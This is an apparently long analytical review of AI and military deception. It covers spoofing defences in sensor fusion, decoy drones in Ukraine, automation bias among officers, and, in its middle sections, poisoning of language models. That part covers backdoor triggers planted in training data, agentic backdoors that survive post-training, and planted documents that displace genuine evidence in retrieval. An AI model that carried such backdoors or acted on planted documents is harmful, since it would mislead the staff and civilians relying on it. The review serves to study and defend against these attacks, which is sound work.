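Suppose the original confidence is 0.6 and each check adds or subtracts 0.2. A contact that passes all three checks reaches the maximum of 1, and one that fails all three drops to 0. The tanker at the buoy fails only the size check, so its confidence rises to 0.8. To prevent this, the developer has to give the size check more weight. If it counts for 0.5, the tanker ends at 0.5. Walter and colleagues leave these amounts to the developer and say that some kinds of behaviour should carry heavier penalties. A lie that passes every check would still raise the confidence.

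Walter and colleagues measured success by loss, the gap between the system's confidence and the truth. Their defence cut the loss by up to 100% for successful patch and spoofing attacks, but by at most 35% for attacks that altered several inputs at once. These are the best results for each type of attack, from one vessel in one stretch of water, and the team was testing its own design. But one would expect a much smaller gain against combined attacks, because the defence depends on at least one sensor contradicting the others.

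Sensors may also disagree when there is no deception. The study notes that an AIS message without a radar echo could mean spoofing, a faulty radar or a stealthy ship. The system therefore keeps the contact and shows the lower score to an operator, who has to decide what the disagreement means.

### Provoking a contradiction

In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) consider an attacker who knows how a vehicle moves, how its controller steers it and how large an error sets off the alarm. Such an attacker can keep the error in each false reading just below the alarm threshold. The defender adds small steering movements that the attacker does not expect, rather than waiting for the sensors to disagree.

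Suppose a drone on a straight course sidesteps 5 metres to the left, and a trusted motion sensor confirms it. If the combined error is at most 2 metres, a satellite-navigation receiver using genuine signals will show a sidestep of 3 to 7 metres. The attacker's false signal is still based on the straight course, so it will produce a reading of −2 to 2 metres. The two ranges do not overlap, so the drone can detect the false signal. A 3-metre sidestep would not guarantee detection, because the genuine range would be 1 to 5 metres and a false reading could fall between 1 and 2.

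Tian and colleagues do the same calculation in many dimensions, using zonotopes, geometric shapes that enclose all the possible readings. Their program chooses movements that separate the ranges of genuine and false readings, while limiting how far the vehicle strays from its task. It can also handle several compromised sensors at once by considering every combination of suspects, a number that doubles with each suspect sensor and reaches 1,024 with ten.

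They tested the method only in simulation, on a drone whose satellite navigation and lidar, a laser range sensor, were under attack. The guarantee holds only if the attacker has left some sensors untouched and does not copy the drone's extra movements, though an enemy watching the drone by radar might be able to copy them. The method also works only on a vehicle that the defender can steer. A headquarters cannot move a suspected enemy launcher, although it can send its own drone to look from another angle.

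### Whether AI favours the finder or the hider

Armies still manage to hide things, despite predictions older than today's AI that they would soon be unable to. According to a 2019 War on the Rocks essay on AI and military deception, Admiral Bill Owens expected at the turn of the century that US commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". Another military leader had promised in the 1990s that it would be possible to find and target anything that moves on the earth's surface within the first quarter of the 21st century, which has now ended.

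The newer argument is that AI can sort through far more sensor data than people can. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, expects this to make forces increasingly difficult to hide, but he also thinks a more transparent battlefield will make camouflage and decoys more valuable. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes a stronger prediction by Christian Brose, head of strategy at the arms company Anduril, that hiding will become far more difficult, "if not impossible". The same article also describes how generative AI can fake radio messages, voices and electronic signatures.

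The 2019 essay, by Edward Geist and Marjory Blumenthal of RAND, a US research organization, argued that AI might help hiders at least as much as finders. Geist and Blumenthal thought deception had rarely dominated war partly because planners went about it haphazardly and commanders hesitated to commit resources to an uncertain result. They imagined "fog of war machines", software that would plan deception systematically. They also doubted that programs for detecting fakes would help much. Such a program needs genuine examples for comparison, and War on the Rocks describes how an enemy could add the typical flaws of fakes to its genuine radio traffic. A detector trained on this traffic would have trouble telling genuine signals from fakes.

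*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report with six co-authors, is more cautious. According to its key findings, which Homeland Security News Wire reprinted under the same title, AI will improve finding by quickly merging data from a growing number of sensors. But armed forces can keep the contest between hiding and finding competitive, partly by using AI to orchestrate sophisticated deception campaigns. The report is presented as a preliminary assessment and recommends more research and experiments on AI tools for deception. Geist is one of the co-authors, so the report and the 2019 essay are not fully independent evidence in favor of the hider.

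For the missile battery in the wood, such software might coordinate the decoy launchers, their heat, their radio traffic and the lorries that appear to supply them. A human staff could plan this for one false battery, but software might do it for fifty and change the plans when enemy drones moved.

Defenders of the finder can reply that using several kinds of sensor makes it harder to deceive. A radar reflector is cheap, but a decoy that also has the right shape, heat and radio signals costs more, and all of these must appear in the right place at the right time. Walter and colleagues make the same argument for ships.

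Checking several kinds of sensors against each other is a good way to counter decoys, but it can also lead the finder to reject real targets. Suppose each of three independent sensors detects a real launcher 80% of the time. All three will detect it only 51% of the time, so a headquarters that requires all three to agree will reject about half of the real launchers. If it requires only two to agree, it will keep about 90% of them, but a decoy then has to fool only two sensors. The finder's advantage therefore depends on how reliably the sensors detect real objects as well as on how many kinds there are. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up AI's main use in war for the short to medium term as "find and fool". According to the paper, AI is faster and better than people at picking objects out of clutter, but also easy to deceive.

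### Decoys in Ukraine

Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine offer some evidence on both arguments. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes these attacks. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that develops decoys, so he has a stake in the subject. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed foam Gerbera drones and wooden Parodiya drones along with its armed Shahed drones. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which makes their radar echo similar to an armed drone's. Maurin cites media reports that half the drones are decoys, but an article he links to from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform puts the share at about 40%.

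The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. At $500,000 a missile, shooting down 50 decoys would cost $25 million, but the decoys would cost less than $500,000. Ukraine has since developed cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. If every Sting hit its target, shooting down 50 decoys would cost $125,000. A decoy can thus lose its financial advantage when the defender finds a cheaper way to respond.

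These decoy drones are meant to show up on radar. They succeed if the defender cannot tell them from armed ones in time, so they are evidence that identification is difficult, not that large forces can hide. Maurin agrees with the finders that concealment alone no longer protects troops moving on a battlefield full of sensors, so he recommends deception.

The drones do not test RAND's idea, since a foam drone with a lens needs no AI to coordinate it, but they suggest that a deception can be useful without being consistent across several sensors. The lens copies only the radar echo. A camera might expose the decoy, but only if it gets a close enough view before the defender has to fire. Maurin expects that a classifier trained on confirmed examples would learn to recognise a known decoy, so each new type would have the advantage of surprise for only a limited time. He says that he has not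 observed the effects of decoys on automated classifiers and presents them as hypotheses.

Maurin did observe a human reaction. On the night of 5 January 2025, his unit did not know who held a trench at Kotlyne that its men were due to occupy. Knowing that the Russians were listening, he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to search the trench. Maurin concluded that the Russians had intercepted the call and sent them to check. The Russians were right to look for a second source, but their search allowed Maurin's unit to learn who held the trench.

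## Poisoning the data and documents that AI systems rely on

False information can be planted from another continent and long in advance, whereas a decoy has to be in the right place while the enemy's sensors are looking. An attacker who wants a headquarters to believe that a missile battery exists could post a photograph the same day, slip a report into a document store a month earlier, or spend two years filling the web with pages that a language model is later trained on. All of these are data poisoning, but they differ in what the attacker needs access to and in how long the effect lasts.

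| Route | What the attacker must reach | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text or images that a developer collects before training | After the next training run, often months later | Until the developer replaces or retrains the model |
| Stored documents | The collection that a language model searches before it answers | Once the system has indexed the document | Until someone removes the document |
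| Open sources that feed military databases | Any public channel from which the military collects | Once an analyst or a program imports the item | Until someone corrects the entry, even if the original post has vanished |

Poisoned training data changes the model itself, so an officer who doubts an answer has no source document to check. If an attacker instead plants a document among those the system searches, the model is unchanged and a careful reader can find the document. A false post may also end up in a database as one of the slow-changing entries that staffs have little reason to recheck.

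*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warns that human analysts and AI systems both draw on Wikipedia, scientific literature and public datasets. One false article can therefore mislead both. An analyst who checks a model's answer against Wikipedia may be relying on the same page that misled the model.

### The 250-document study

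Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

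The documents were meant to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, the trigger. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger, a harmless behaviour, and write normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack's success depended far more on their number than on their share of the text.

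Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This finding matters to armed forces that adapt commercial models with their own data. Outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data, and the researchers note that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors.

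The experiments don't support applying the result to a language model "of any size", as ExecutiveGov's trade-press article *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* does. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours more harmful than gibberish. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting material into the training set, not producing enough of it. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant.

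Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a trigger in the early training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, more strongly in the larger models, and ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. But in the main experiments the poison made up a thousandth of the training text, a far larger share than 250 documents would be for a 13-billion-parameter model. The study therefore doesn't show that a few hundred documents would reliably produce a harmful agent.

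### Getting false text into a training set

Developers collect much of their training text from the web and filter it heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would survive this process. They took about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the comments so as not to post on real sites. They multiplied three probabilities:

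chance of inclusion = page has comments × comment survives text extraction × page passes the filters

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final data. That is a lot for a person but feasible for a network of automated accounts. The 0.13% estimate covers one publicly documented set of filters, and companies may use stricter ones. It may also be too high because some sites block automated posting in ways that the archive doesn't show.

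The team then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% without it. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

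Larger models lost more of the poison in Graf's experiments, but they kept more of it in Hu's. One possible reason is that tuning includes many ordinary questions, which can correct a general preference but never set off a hidden trigger. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. If this is right, attackers would find it harder to plant a broad bias towards one state's version of events than a reaction to one phrase, but they would still need to get that phrase to the model at the right moment.

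Graf and colleagues also expect that attackers could more easily saturate the available text in languages that have less text online. A military model for such a language may therefore be more exposed than an English one.

### Planted documents in retrieval systems

In retrieval, a language model looks up stored documents and uses them to write its answer. Typically, a search program converts the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the few passages closest in meaning to the question.

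A planted document can do harm at the search stage, before the model processes any text. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) explains that a document that resembles the question can displace genuine evidence. Suppose an officer asks whether there is a launcher in the wood, and the model receives the five passages that match the question most closely. A drone report that the wood is empty ranks third. If three planted documents match more closely, the drone report drops to sixth and the model does not receive it, though the answer may still cite five documents.

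Early attacks of this kind often produced odd text because the attacker chose words to suit the search program. Newer methods produce more natural documents. According to *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, some of these documents include signs of authority and a self-contained chain of evidence, and the attacker doesn't need access to the search program's inner workings.

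*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested how well people notice such documents. Ten annotators with research experience in language technology read 600 documents, a quarter of them genuine. They flagged 56.7% of the documents made with an older method called PoisonedRAG, but only 14.7% (22 of 150) of those made with the new one. The paper cautions that this does not prove the new documents are indistinguishable from genuine ones, since a larger sample might reveal a difference.

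The same study planted one document for each of 3,452 questions and varied the size of the collection. The attack generally became less successful as the collection grew, because more genuine documents competed for the few places among the retrieved documents. A huge military archive may still offer little protection, because the competition probably depends on how many genuine documents address the question, and an archive of ten million may hold only two about a particular wood.

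Such experiments also assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection. For a closed military archive, this would require an insider, a break-in, or a routine import of public material.

### Propaganda in chatbot answers

The Pravda network shows what an attacker can do with public material alone. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes hundreds of sites that republish pro-Kremlin content, much of it machine-translated, for more than 80 countries and regions. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in one year, according to the Russian news outlet Meduza (2025).

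NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to heise online's *Poisoning training data*, the chatbots repeated the false content in 33% of cases. The questions were about the network's own stories, so this figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see its propaganda. ndurner, a private blogger who retried some of the questions, could find only five of the 15 in public, which makes the audit hard to repeat.

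One of the five asks why Zelensky banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and so presents the false claim as fact. Reliable outlets often write little about events that never happened, and a web search may mainly find the sites that invented the story. A chatbot can then repeat the story even if its training data contain no propaganda.

There is better evidence that some of the material reached training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found content from the network in Common Crawl, along with material from the Russian broadcaster RT and from Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. The researchers could sometimes prompt a major open-weights model, which anyone can download, to reproduce such content almost word for word. This suggests the model learned the text, but deliberate prompting doesn't show how often the text affects normal answers.

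The network's share of the web archive is small. In *The Digital Poisoners*, a personal blog post, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains associated with the network. He counted 3,783 documents for 2013 and reports a fivefold increase since then. Even if all twelve years had five times the 2013 figure, the total would be about 227,000, or fewer than one document in 100,000. The count may be too high, because DFRLab dates the network's activity only from 2014.

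The 250-document study makes a small share less reassuring, because it found that the number of documents mattered more than their share. But those documents all trained the model on the same artificial association, which no other text contradicted, whereas propaganda articles cover thousands of subjects and compete with genuine reporting. There is therefore strong evidence that propaganda appears in chatbot answers, but only weak evidence of how often.

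For a military database, the copies may be the bigger problem. A hundred sites with one origin should count as one source, as should the photograph, article and summary that looked like three reports of a launcher. Translation makes the copying harder to detect, because a program that looks for identical text won't match a Polish version with an Arabic one. When a Wikipedia editor cites one of the sites, the claim also appears in a more respectable source.

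### Why mixing secret and open data widens the opening

The demand for data that CSET describes also leads armed forces to combine their own intelligence with commercial and public material, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, lists data brokers among Maven's sources, and The Nation (2026) adds news feeds and government records.

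An attacker who cannot tamper with secret sources can still change an AI system's conclusion by posting false information publicly. Suppose accurate satellite images and intercepted signals indicate a 30% chance that a launcher is present, or odds of 3 to 7, and the headquarters will act above 80%. If the attacker posts a false photograph and the AI system gives it a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise to 30 to 7, or about 81%, which is enough for the headquarters to act.

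The combined assessment usually carries the classification of its most secret item. The marking only restricts who may read the assessment, but a busy reader could easily take "secret" to mean "reliable". If the summary omits where each item came from, the reader cannot see that the decisive evidence was a public post.

Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that the Pentagon announced deals in May 2026 to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks. A closed network can keep intruders away from a commercial language model, but it cannot remove anything the model learned from the public web before it was installed.

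### No confirmed military case

No one has publicly confirmed a case of an enemy poisoning a military AI system. In Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, the analyst Mark Ginsberg says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. Hershkovitz treats the threat as practical and serious, but his four main cases are all civilian: Microsoft's Tay chatbot; Wikipedia and a public image dataset; the Pravda network; and a research study on dosing the blood thinner warfarin. US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system combined secret and open data, but Homeland Security News Wire's account mentions no planted material.

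The military consequences are still mostly projections. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, warns that failures in such systems could lead to misidentified targets, more civilian harm or unintended escalation, even with a human formally in control. Civilian experiments have shown that planted data can change a model's output, which makes part of this scenario plausible. They haven't shown that an enemy could get such data into a particular military system, or that staff would then act on the false answer.

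The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no attack has happened, because armed forces have reasons to keep attacks secret and a successful poisoning could look like an ordinary error. Without confirmed cases, nobody can give a well-founded estimate of how common such attacks are.

Ginsberg points out that governments also distort training data by restricting information. Iran has shut down its internet, Israel restricts reporters' access to Gaza, Gulf states control reporting on missile strikes, and the US government has pressed satellite companies to limit what they publish. A model trained on the remaining material will have gaps, and searching for fake documents will not reveal them.

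### The proposal to poison adversaries' data

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States covertly corrupt the data behind Chinese and Russian military AI. The poisoning would take place in peacetime under Title 50 of the US Code, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. An enemy drone's classifier might then fail to recognise American vehicles. Conti thinks the most effective way to deliver the poison would be through human agents with access to laboratories, contractors or datasets, though this would be difficult and risky.

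Poisoning could succeed without fooling every system, because an enemy that lost trust in its targeting software might return to slower human methods. Conti also wants planners to follow the principles of the law of armed conflict even where it doesn't formally apply. Planners would target only military systems and design triggers that work only in defined military situations.

Conti concedes that the United States is particularly vulnerable to retaliation because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. He also acknowledges that an adversary might keep using a corrupted system and blame Washington if it killed civilians, and that the operations could reduce trust in AI worldwide. He still thinks national security justifies the operations, provided that planners accept legal and ethical oversight.

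The objection about civilian spread is hardest to answer when the poison enters public data. Homeland Security News Wire warns that an operation meant only to fool a targeting system could cause economic losses and civilian harm. A false page put on the web for a Chinese developer is also available to hospitals, banks and allied armies. A narrow trigger can limit the spread of harm, and the poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' tests almost never misbehaved without their trigger. But a classifier that has learned false features of a military vehicle could also mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Poison in a closed military dataset would be less likely to spread, but placing it there would require the riskier access that Conti describes.

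Escalation is the other main objection. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study for the UK Foreign Office, examined five scenarios and found that an attack can be hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction, which creates room for miscalculation. Where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, an attack on one could also accidentally hit the other. RAND recommends clear red lines and channels for communicating with adversaries. These are hard to reconcile with Conti's plan, because a government that wants to deny an operation cannot easily reassure the other side about its limits.

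The Atlantic Council expects escalation to depend on physical effects, not on whether the target uses AI. This supports Conti's argument as long as poisoning only slows the enemy down. But the planner cannot be sure what a corrupted model will do years later in an unforeseen crisis.

### What the defences can and cannot do

A record of where each item came from is the most useful defence for military databases. It lets a program count a hundred copies as one source and a staff trace every conclusion that used a document later found to be false. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and checking for text that appears between two visits to the same page. But even a complete record can't establish that an item is true, because a named witness can lie and a real photograph can show a decoy.

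Data curation, the selection and cleaning of training text, removes most planted comments, mainly because it removes most comments of any kind. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of the planted comments that survived text extraction also passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the natural ones. The filters scored each page's general quality and had almost no ability to detect hostile text. Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. Rewriting removed the more artificial kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

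*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes a similar defence for retrieval systems, which paraphrases each document before the search. This can break poisons that depend on particular words, but it would probably help less against a fluent document whose false claim survives paraphrasing. Any such filter also needs testing on genuine documents, since one that blocked the drone report about the wood would achieve the attacker's aim.

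Hidden triggers are difficult to test for because the tester doesn't know what to look for. If the trigger could be any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and testing a million per second would take about four years. Getting close to the trigger doesn't help much, since similar phrases usually did not set off the backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Testers can narrow the search by looking for odd associations in the training data or inside the model. Anthropic thinks this somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. However, only the developer is sure to have this advantage, because a military customer may never see a commercial model's training data.

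DFRLab says the only fix for a poisoned model is a full and very expensive retraining. Souly and colleagues' results are a little more hopeful, since further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They could measure the decline because they knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know it could still continue the clean training, but would have no direct way to tell whether it had worked.

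## How overload and trust in the machine weaken human checking

If the sensors and software both miss a false item, a staff officer can still catch it. Armed forces count on this last check, but an attacker can weaken it without tampering with the software, by giving officers more items than they can examine or by exploiting their trust in the machine.

### More alerts than the staff can examine

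Suppose the software at a headquarters raises 120 alerts an hour and the officers on duty can examine 30. If they pick at random, each alert has a 25% chance of a human check. An attacker then uses decoys, false signals and planted posts to trigger another 240 alerts an hour, each plausible enough that nobody can dismiss it at a glance. The officers still examine 30, but now out of 360:

share examined = alerts the staff can examine ÷ (original alerts + false alerts) = 30 ÷ (120 + 240) ≈ 8%

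The alert about the real missile launcher is still in the system, but eleven times out of twelve nobody will open it. This is cognitive overload, and the attacker has caused it without making any false alert convincing, because each one only has to seem worth checking.

Real staffs don't pick alerts at random, but other ways of coping also have drawbacks. If the officers take alerts in order of arrival, a queue of 90 builds up in the first hour even without an attack, and the last alert in it waits three hours. With the false alerts, the queue grows to 330 and the wait to 11 hours, by which time a mobile launcher could be far away. If the officers instead try to examine every alert, the time one officer can spend on each falls from two minutes, at 30 alerts an hour, to ten seconds, at 360.

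The headquarters could restore the original 25% by tripling the number of officers. Maven, however, has made targeting staffs much smaller.

### Attacking the filter instead of the staff

Most headquarters would let software sort the alerts. Suppose a filter scores each alert and shows the officers the top 30, which include 90% of the important ones. Without the filter, the officers would see only 25% of the important alerts. The filter also protects against a crude flood of false alerts, since those with low scores never reach the list.

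The attacker then has to exploit the ranking rule. Suppose the rule gives five points for radio signals typical of a launcher, three for a position near the front and two for a warm engine. Thirty false alerts with all ten points can take every place on the list. If officers picked alerts at random, the attacker would need 1,080 false alerts an hour just to cut the share examined to 2.5%. The attacker can also keep the real launcher's radio off and its engine cold, so that it scores only three points and drops off the list.

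Both methods require some knowledge of the rule. An attacker could guess much of it from what commanders usually care about, or send one false signal at a time and watch which ones attract a drone. High-scoring fakes also cost more, because each has to copy several features of a real launcher. A good filter can merge alerts that share an origin, so the attacker has to vary the fakes. The filter therefore makes the attack harder, but it also means far fewer false alerts can do the damage.

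In a US Air Force exercise called DASH 2, software from two vendors produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle-management problems, or about 300 for each, according to RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025). The software ranked the solutions by how well they fitted the commander's intent and the situation. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need two and a half hours for a single problem, so in practice officers would look at only the top few. The exercise was meant to relieve cognitive overload, and a ranked list probably does. But the officers then depend on the ranking for everything they don't read, and the number of solutions doesn't measure their quality.

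### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine missed

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. An officer commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, for example by ordering a strike on a decoy because the software marked it as a launcher. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of US Army cadets, takes this distinction from earlier research on automation and adds that in severe cases people follow the machine even when they have contradictory evidence.

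An attacker can try to induce an error of commission to make a headquarters waste missiles, or an error of omission to protect a real battery. Omissions are probably harder to discover, because they leave no decision for anyone to review. People also tend to judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, so an overlooked battery may lead to a less thorough inquiry than a strike on the wrong building.

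A reliable system can make both errors more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If the software is right 99 times out of 100, an officer who checks 30 alerts an hour will find a mistake only about once every three hours and may reasonably decide to spend the time on something else. That reasoning holds for random errors, but an attacker can leave the system alone for months while the staff learn to rely on it, then introduce a false item at a critical moment.

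Time pressure should worsen both errors. An officer with two minutes can open the drone image and look for an older report on the same wood, but one with ten seconds can do little more than read the software's label and score, which makes an error of commission more likely. Errors of omission also become more likely because nobody has time to search the parts of the map without alerts.

The experimental evidence for this effect is indirect. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that task difficulty affected how people responded to advice. But difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of an aircraft was hidden, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of time.

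### The fabricated video in a NATO experiment

Experienced planners reportedly made a serious mistake under time pressure in a NATO experiment in late 2025. The known account, *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, is by Rauschenbach, the head of Reality Defender's public-sector business. The company sells software for detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI, and it made the fake video for the experiment.

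According to Rauschenbach, the planners were given trusted analytical tools and detailed, verified reports that indicated no imminent threat. They also received deepfakes and hostile analytical tools. They repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of one fabricated news video and ordered military action against a fictional region. Rauschenbach says the results show "unequivocally" that deepfakes can affect decisions despite accurate reporting.

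Her account doesn't give the number of participants, mention a control group or include any data. Without a control group, readers cannot tell how much the video affected the planners' decisions. For example, if 12 of 20 planners ordered action after seeing the video, and 10 of another 20 did so after seeing only the accurate reports, the video would have made little difference. Planners in an exercise may also assume that the organisers included a dramatic video for a reason, and they know that nobody will die if they act on it.

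NATO's publications do not confirm the result. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025) covers the final event of the programme that Rauschenbach names, held in Istanbul in October. It describes work on drones, sea mines and secure communications, but no deepfake test. *Innovation Continuum 2025 successfully wraps up in Türkiye* (2025), from NCIA, the NATO agency that Rauschenbach names as a partner, does not mention one either. In February 2026, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026) listed cognitive warfare among the priorities for the coming year but did not mention the experiment. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* repeats the company's post and adds no independent evidence.

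The only evidence for the result is a description by a company with a product to sell. NATO doesn't have to publish every trial, so its silence doesn't mean that the experiment never took place. Rauschenbach concludes that the planners' mistake was "not a failure of training" and that forces urgently need automated detection. But she reports no comparison between planners with different training, or between planners with and without a detector, that could support either conclusion.

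If the account is accurate, the planners overrode trusted tools and verified reports because a video seemed more convincing. This was not automation bias in the usual sense, because more trust in the right software would have helped them.

### Controlled experiments on advice from a machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a design that avoids most of these problems. In 2022, they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

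After answering, each participant received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. The participant could then keep or change the answer. In control rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

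Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same is true of officers in headquarters, a short introductory course could leave them more prone to trusting AI too much than no course would. But the participants were ordinary adults, and many people have used AI far more since 2022.

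Experiments with military personnel are rare. Kahn and colleagues say theirs provides the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, they gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

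| Measure | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The predicted chances are more useful for a headquarters because they show how likely people are to follow wrong advice once they receive it. They come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes to it and skill in the practice rounds. Even after these adjustments, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice.

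Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The samples differ in other ways. All the cadets studied at one American academy and answered three years after the public sample, which came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

Overall, the cadets also changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public. Someone who rarely changes an answer will rarely be misled by bad advice, but will also benefit less from good advice. So some of the cadets' advantage may come from being harder to persuade rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

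Kahn and colleagues find evidence of better judgment in how the cadets responded to the adviser's description. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the two figures were almost the same. The description had no bearing on accuracy in this experiment, because the experimenters chose the correct and incorrect advice at random. In real life, it makes sense to give more weight to a tested system. This habit would help the cadets against a badly built system, but could hurt them if an attacker had found a way to fool a well-tested one.

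The experiment also leaves out errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues note. Participants always had a picture to classify, so they never had to notice an aircraft that the software had failed to report. The results are therefore relevant to an officer who examines a decoy that the software has marked as a launcher, but not to one who never looks at the wood because no alert appeared.

Civilian experiments suggest that the way a system presents its advice can change how people use it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several displays and found that showing the AI's certainty as a number significantly improved people's ability to tell when to rely on it. Showing the AI's past performance probably led people to rely on it more, even when it was wrong. But a certainty score helps only if it is accurate, and a false report that passes a tracker's gate can reduce the tracker's stated error.

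### Too little trust in a correct machine

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. They conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups, at about 45% compared with 9% or less. The gap is probably much smaller, because they counted every failure to switch after correct advice as aversion. Judging by the number of rounds in their totals, they seem to have included people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

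*Adjust for Trust* (2025), a set of civilian experiments, uses a stricter measure. It counts only the cases in which a person's first answer differs from the machine's. Under-reliance is the share of those cases in which the machine is right and the person doesn't switch:

under-reliance = refusals to switch to correct advice ÷ all disagreements in which the machine is right

Suppose the machine is right in 100 rounds and the person already agrees with it in 70. In the other 30, the person refuses to switch 12 times. Under-reliance is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Counting every round without a switch would give 82%, because it would include the 70 rounds in which the person already agreed.

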